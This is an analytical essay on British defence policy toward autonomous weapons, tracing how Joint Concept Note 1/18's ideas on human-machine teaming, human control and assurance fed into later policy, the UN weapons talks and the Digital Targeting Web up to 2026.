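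Blinding lasers offer a closer precedent. In 1995 the members of the UN convention that now hosts the talks on autonomous weapons agreed to ban lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, before armies had brought them into general use. Because the ban defines the weapon by what it is designed to do to people, armies could keep their lasers for finding ranges and guiding bombs. A rule for autonomous weapons could similarly regulate the act of selecting and attacking a target without human control, and nobody would have to settle what counts as AI.

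The Ministry also suggested that some highly automated weapons might eventually comply better with two principles of the law of armed conflict. *Distinction* requires forces to attack only military targets. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. If machines did better on both counts, a state might find it hard to justify not using them.

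Machines could plausibly improve compliance with the rule of distinction. One that tells a tank from a bus more reliably than a frightened nineteen-year-old would save lives. Proportionality is a different kind of problem, because somebody has to weigh expected deaths against the value of a target, and that value depends on the rest of the battle. The Ministry's case for human-machine teams depends on people being better than machines at that kind of judgement, so the hope of better compliance is plausible only for distinction.

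A weapon can be more precise without taking the choice of target away from a person. A munition can use a better sensor to check a target that a person has chosen, and abort the strike if the supposed tank is a bus. The argument for autonomy is strongest when a person has no time to choose, as with missiles heading for a ship, and most proposals for regulation could allow for that. It is much weaker for a weapon that searches for people in a town without supervision. Advocates would also have to show that the weapon complied better with the law.

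### Accountability and control

The Ministry asked for "effective mechanisms to demonstrate meaningful human accountability", while campaigners, notably Article 36, ask for "meaningful human control". An inquiry can establish who is accountable for an attack after it has happened, but control concerns what a person knows and can change while the attack is still under way. Article 36 ties control to force against targets "in particular places and at particular points in time".

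In the example of the munition over the valley, a colonel signs the order, the log records the signature, and everyone agrees that the colonel will answer for the result. The colonel is accountable but has very little control, because he or she doesn't know which vehicle the munition will hit or whether there will be children next to it. The officer in the F-18 case was in much the same position. The Ministry's concern with oversight in combat shows that it cared about more than blame, but on weapons it committed itself to accountability, which is a weaker requirement than control.

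### From a definition to a standard

Article 36 had advised the government not to rush into a new definition and to spell out what human control should consist of. British officials did roughly that in August 2018, in a paper for the UN weapons talks. They described control as something exercised throughout a weapon's life, through design, testing, training, rules of engagement and the choice of targets, rather than mainly at the moment of firing. This is a realistic account of how armed forces restrain their weapons, but careful work at the early stages could be used to justify having nobody supervise the weapon later.

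The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), which accompanied the Defence AI Strategy, states the new position most fully. It requires *context-appropriate human involvement* in weapons that "identify, select and attack targets". It drops the requirement to understand intent, and its wording is close to the common description. Britain still says it has no "fully autonomous" weapons and won't develop them, but by that term it now means weapons that attack without such involvement.

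A person can be involved by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting its operating limits beforehand. The Ministry gives the example of a ship under attack from hypersonic weapons, where the ship's defences may have to fire faster than anyone could react. Phalanx easily meets this requirement for human involvement. The munition over the valley might also meet it, if somebody decides that the area, the two hours and the list of targets are sufficient limits.

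The Ministry decides case by case whether a weapon meets the standard, alongside the legal reviews that every new weapon must undergo. Unlike the old definition, which was firm but applied to no real weapons, the standard covers real weapons but has no fixed threshold. It is still an improvement, because a member of parliament can now ask what human involvement a particular weapon has and expect an answer. However, the Ministry made only limited use of outside advice. Richard Moyes, the managing director of Article 36, sat on its AI ethics panel, which helped write the general principles in the policy but had no part in the policy on lethal autonomous weapons.

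In December 2023 a second Lords committee took up the missing definition in its report *Proceed with Caution*. It proposed that the government define "fully" autonomous weapons as those that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets with lethal force without further interaction from an operator. The government replied in February 2024 that it would not adopt an official definition. The Ministry had told the committee that a narrow definition could date quickly and hinder international talks. This was the second time in six years that the government had refused what was in effect a Lords request to say what Britain was promising not to build, and it no longer had even the earlier definition, which had covered too little.

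### Geneva, November 2026

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 members decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft the elements of an "instrument", leaving open whether it would be binding. By September 2025, 42 states thought the draft ready for negotiation, including France, Germany and 12 other NATO members. Britain did not join them, according to Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*. A year later the number was above 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). By then the experts had adopted their report by consensus, according to a United Nations transcript.

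Britain supported the forum. In May 2025 it helped lead a joint statement in New York calling the convention the best chance of progress, which the campaign group Article 36 saw as an attempt to stop states from discussing the subject anywhere else. In a working paper later that year, the United Kingdom (2025) described the experts' discussions as "constructive and detailed". The draft was also fairly close to British policy. It called for "appropriate human judgement and control" and did not ban autonomous weapons that target people, although Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wanted such a ban.

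At the review conference in November 2026, Britain, like France and Germany, resisted a binding law and favoured a non-binding agreement, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of *Guardian* reporting. Calling for negotiations had therefore not committed anyone to a treaty. Russia led the objections, and after an all-night session the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

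A different British position would probably not have changed the outcome, given Russia's. Still, it is hard to see what Britain would lose by accepting as law a standard it says it already follows. In 2022 the UK Ministry of Defence said it preferred norms to a treaty because states would struggle to agree on definitions and new technology could make the rules redundant or let others get round them. Another reason may be that a treaty would give other governments grounds to dispute what counts as appropriate involvement, which the Ministry now decides for itself.

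The argument that it is too early for rules has weakened. Brazil's delegate told the conference that autonomous weapons were "already in use and being further developed". Activists cited by ABC News said, more cautiously, that armed drones able to strike targets independently had appeared in a few conflict zones but were not yet widespread.

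## What later defence AI policy took from the note

British defence policy since 2018 has a lot in common with Joint Concept Note 1/18, but the similarity alone doesn't show that the note influenced it. Officials may have cited the note, repeated its ideas without credit, or taken the same ideas from the note's own sources.

Later policy and the note may often have drawn on the same source, because DCDC did not invent human-machine teaming. In 2014 the Pentagon launched its "third offset" strategy, an attempt to keep a technological lead over China and Russia. Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary who championed it, put cooperation between people and machines at its centre. In 2015 he argued for it by citing the same amateur chess victory that DCDC cited three years later. The American think tank SCSP (2024) still presents teaming as part of an offset strategy, and cites a speech Work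 gave in April 2016. A British official who recommended human-machine teams in 2022 could have got the idea from Washington, as DCDC may have done.

### The Army cites the note

*Approach to Robotics and Autonomous Systems: Generating Human-Machine Teams* (British Army, 2022), a draft from January 2022, cites JCN 1/18. It also thanks DCDC, which wrote the note, among others, for reviewing the draft. The review is better evidence of influence than the citation because it gave DCDC a chance to shape the Army's plan.

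The citation appears in the glossary, as the source for the definition of "human-machine team". The wording closely matches the summary of the note on the UK Ministry of Defence website. The statement that teaming "articulates the challenges and opportunities" of robots and AI describes a publication, not a team. The Army plainly knew of the note, but the entry is poor evidence that anyone had read it closely.

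In the same glossary, the Army's definition of an automated system matches the note's, but both come from the British supplement to NATO terminology. For "autonomy" the Army instead used a Dstl definition, under which a system determines "its own course of action by making its own decisions". A machine can meet that definition without understanding anyone's intent. The Army thus adopted a less demanding definition five months before the Ministry did so for weapons in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*.

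The Army's plan has three stages, as the note's forecast does. In "enhanced" teams, soldiers control machines as tools added to existing units. In "integrated" teams, planners design units around both soldiers and machines, and soldiers give the machines tasks. In "supervised" teams, the machines outperform people and need only supervision. The note's "augment" phase also adds machines to existing forces. In its "supersede" phase, however, equipment becomes obsolete, whereas in the Army's last stage people have less to do. The Army also committed itself to dates, which DCDC had refused to give. It wanted one light brigade with robots by 2025, brigades designed around them by 2030, and robots at every level of a division by 2035.

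The supervised team is hard to reconcile with DCDC's and Hawley's warnings about people who only monitor. The Army's diagram shows trust growing with the technology while the burden on the user shrinks, but in the text the Army argues that trust should be "optimised rather than simply maximised", because operators who trust too much come to rely on systems they may not understand. The Army also went beyond the note by considering trust outside the team. Regulators have to trust soldiers before they will grant permissions, and society has to trust the regulators.

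The two papers also differ on how to choose a machine's level of autonomy. DCDC tied it mainly to risk, while the Army listed the complexity of the surroundings and the mission, and the distance from human control. Those factors mostly determine how much autonomy a machine needs. A drone beyond radio range needs a great deal, but a cautious commander would allow it very little over a crowded town.

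The Army said that commanders would remain "wholly accountable" for what the machines do, and that military systems would always keep a "safety catch", but it did not explain what the catch would be. One of its illustrations shows a digital display laid over a battlefield, with a target labelled "25% collateral damage" and "engagement authorised". It does not show who authorised the attack or what the 25% measures. If a commander accepted full accountability based on that label, the decision would be close to what DCDC called the "illusion of a human made decision".

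### From an idea to named duties

The Defence AI Strategy of June 2022 made human-machine teaming the Ministry's default approach to adopting AI, citing ethical and legal as well as military reasons. Teaming was the note's central idea, though by then it was also a familiar American one. The strategy added institutions that were not in the note, including a Defence AI Centre to develop the technology and spread it through the forces. It also promised to maintain human political control of Britain's nuclear weapons regardless of any use of AI.

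The ethical principles that the Ministry published alongside the strategy are closer to the lists adopted by the US Department of Defense in 2020 and NATO in 2021 than to JCN 1/18. All three lists cover responsibility, reliability and bias. The note also calls for accountability, but the Ministry's principles would probably be much the same if DCDC had never written it.

JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, turned the principles into instructions in November 2024. A joint service publication is a rulebook for the whole Ministry, so its rules are binding, unlike a concept note's proposals. JSP 936 requires the main defence organisations to have a Responsible AI Senior Officer. Project teams must assess ethical risks, and must test and document their systems from design through to disposal. DCDC had asked for testing regimes and an accountable human without saying who should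 provide either, so assigning these responsibilities is the largest practical addition to its work. However, the officer who answers for an organisation's use of AI is unlikely to be the person monitoring the system when a weapon fires. The rulebook also keeps the idea of teaming. In a passage quoted by POST, Parliament's science and technology office, the Ministry expects AI to preserve Britain's military advantage "when operated alongside human decision-makers".

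DCDC returned to the subject in 2024 with five short, unedited papers to prepare for a new joint concept note on command. The fourth, Walker and Smeddle's *Decision-making* (2024), asked how "human-machine teamed decision-makers" make decisions. Walker and Smeddle took for granted the teams that DCDC had to argue for in 2018. They also cited research on whether a machine must be conscious to understand anything. The answer would have mattered a good deal to the note's definition of an autonomous system.

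NATO's science organisation held a symposium on human-autonomy teaming, HFM-300, later in 2018, and the Australian Army published a robotics strategy with similar ideas the same year. Both came within months of the note, so they more likely reflect a common interest than British influence.

JCN 2/17, the companion note on command, has been withdrawn, but in May 2026 the official page for JCN 1/18 carried no withdrawal notice. That makes JCN 1/18 current, but only in a weak sense, since a concept note can stay on a website for years without anybody using it.

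### Automation by default

The largest test of the note's ideas is the Digital Targeting Web, which will link sensors, decision-makers and weapons across the armed forces. The Ministry announced it in May 2025. In June, the Strategic Defence Review pledged more than £1 billion for it, according to *The UK's Digital Targeting Web* (2026) by the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank. The government promised a first working version in 2026 and the full web in 2027.

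POST gives an example of how it might work. A ground radar detects what may be an enemy tank, and the system alerts a commander that a reconnaissance drone is close enough to check. Once the drone confirms the tank's position, the system matches the target to the best weapon nearby, which could be artillery, a tank or an armed drone.

Parts of this already exist. The Army tried a prototype of its own targeting system, Asgard, on a NATO exercise in Estonia in 2025. In January 2026 the Ministry named 26 companies with four-year contracts under the programme, according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems*. Critics told the magazine that faster targeting would inevitably kill more civilians.

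In March 2026 officials showed companies slides about the web that listed "automation by default, human by exception" as a strategic principle, according to RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026). The note's lexicon defines automation as following preset rules, so the phrase does not necessarily mean that machines would choose their own course of action.

"Human by exception" is partly consistent with the note's variable autonomy, since both save human attention for where it matters most. They conflict over who decides that a case deserves attention. Under variable autonomy, a person judges the risk and sets the machine's freedom accordingly, whereas under "human by exception" the machine carries on unless something, often software, marks the case as unusual. This is very close to the approach DCDC rejected in 2018 of automating what you can and leaving people the rest.

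Suppose, using invented numbers, that the web handles 400 targets a day, eight of them mistakes, and refers 20 to an officer as exceptions. If the 20 include six of the mistakes, the other two go ahead without review. The officer also sees only the strangest cases and has little idea what the 380 routine ones look like, and so is poorly prepared to respond if the filter itself fails.

The slogan would be harmless if it applied only to collecting and sorting data. For example, nobody needs to be in the loop when a program converts map coordinates by default. But the slogan sets no limit on what is done by default, and RUSI found that people who work in targeting had no common understanding of how their jobs would change.

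The Ministry gave companies a fuller account in *The Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026*, a list of problems it wants industry to solve. There it asks for "Human-Machine Teaming" by name as a way to shorten the targeting cycle, without mentioning JCN 1/18. AI would find and rank potential threats, and human operators would validate the results and make sure they complied with the rules of engagement. The results of Vaccaro and colleagues gave little support to this approve-or-reject arrangement.

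The book's requirement that humans stay in the loop, "augmenting decision making rather than taking the decisions", is also badly worded. Taken literally, it means that the machine decides and the human assists. Given the rest of the passage, the Ministry almost certainly meant the reverse, but the wording matters because companies are supposed to design targeting software from this document.

### Do safeguards slow things down?

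Another principle on the March slides was that "assurance, legalities, ethics and security must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". RUSI replied that this misunderstands what safeguards are for. Legal reviews and technical checks add steps, which take time, and its researchers thought that even automated ones could not speed up targeting, just as friction cannot speed up a moving object. Fujitsu, Leonardo, Systematic and Thales, which funded the research, all sell technology to armed forces, so the criticism does not obviously serve their interests.

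The objection is right about checks that people carry out after a target has been found, but it is too strong for work done beforehand. Software with an up-to-date list of protected sites can rule out a hospital faster than an officer searching a database, and a commander who has seen good test results may hesitate less. These safeguards still take more time than having no checks, but they could be faster than the checks British forces use now.

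The wish for fewer staff puts pressure on human judgement, as does speed. RUSI mentions a European general who wants to identify 3,000 targets a day, or one every 29 seconds. If each target needed ten minutes of somebody's time, reviewing them all would take 500 hours, or about 63 people working eight-hour shifts. A large headquarters could manage that if it chose to, except for targets that disappear within minutes. But part of the attraction of targeting software is that it needs fewer staff. The note has the same tension, because DCDC expected AI to shrink headquarters and also wanted people to keep exercising judgement.

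Ministers would have to change their habits as well. In recent campaigns they and senior officials followed sensitive strikes closely, which was manageable when planning took weeks. RUSI expects that with hundreds of strikes a day, junior commanders will make most of the decisions while ministers bear the political consequences. DCDC had proposed extending mission command to machines, but delegating a strike to software will be no easier for a government that already finds it hard to delegate one to a major.

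The stated policy has not changed. Britain requires "meaningful human control" of AI-enabled systems, including human responsibility and accountability, according to POST. For weapons, this means human involvement appropriate to the context. But in May 2026 the Financial Times reported in *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* that defence ministers were re-examining the requirement and that some officials wanted human involvement to become optional. Al Carns, as armed forces minister, said there must be a human in the loop but also the ability to "take the human out of the loop when required".

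Existing policy may already allow what Carns described, because setting a weapon's limits in advance can count as human involvement. Making that involvement optional would go further, because nobody would have to set limits. Any decision now belongs to a different government. By September Britain had a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, and its third defence secretary of the summer, Wes Streeting, according to Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026). In October, Cole and Wilkinson wrote in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) that the new government had "doubled down" on its ambitions for AI.

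### What became of the recommendations

DCDC's proposals on skills have made the least progress. In 2018 it proposed a register of security-cleared experts. Eight years later the Ministry of Defence was asking industry how it might find skilled people among its own staff, reservists and the wider workforce and call on them quickly, which is more or less what the register was for. In November 2026 RUSI was still urging the Ministry to fix shortages of digital skills in the organisations that design, test and run the targeting web.

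The Ministry's data is still fragmented, as it was in 2018. The first challenge in the 2026 book is to share data held in "siloed" systems. The Ministry now insists on owning the definitions that give its data a consistent meaning, which should make it harder for a supplier to lock the Ministry in. But POST says the Digital Backbone, the shared infrastructure the web depends on, is behind schedule.

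Procurement has improved more, at least in how the forces say they want to buy equipment. The British Army called for "spiral" acquisition, in which it fields an early version and keeps upgrading it, and for a looser definition of when equipment counts as in service. The targeting web is to have a modular design with open standards, so that new sensors or programs can be added without rebuilding it. These plans fit the note's advice on short service lives and open control systems, but the Ministry could have learned the same approach from software companies, which had used it for years.

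Funding has been slower. The web's money depended on the Defence Investment Plan, which the government published in the summer of 2026 after long delays. In March, witnesses had told Parliament's Defence Committee how the delay was affecting industry. According to Drone Wars UK, the plan makes a new Uncrewed Systems Centre in Swindon responsible for supporting the web. The centre will develop and test drones with companies in a 545,000-square-foot building. This gives the constant experimentation that DCDC wanted a permanent site, but a small company can't survive for a year on the promise of a contract while the Treasury and the Ministry settle a budget.

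The note also called for headquarters staff to practise working without the new systems. The Challenge Book treats failure mainly as an engineering problem. The web should keep its most important functions when an enemy jams its links, and catch up when the links are restored. Training is supposed to simulate those conditions, which is useful, but staff who have only trained with the web running slowly have not practised working without it.

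The Ministry followed the note's advice most fully on assurance, since JSP 936 gives named people duties that did not exist in 2018. The methods for assuring AI are less advanced than the rules. The Ministry wants automated reviews to check each update to the web continuously, so that the people responsible for its safety don't have to rely on long manual assessments, but DCDC had acknowledged that machines that help people monitor other machines can also fail. In 2026 the Ministry asked industry, among other things, how to test and assure the models it plans to use. DCDC had expected testing and assurance to be the constraint that determined how much AI the forces could have.
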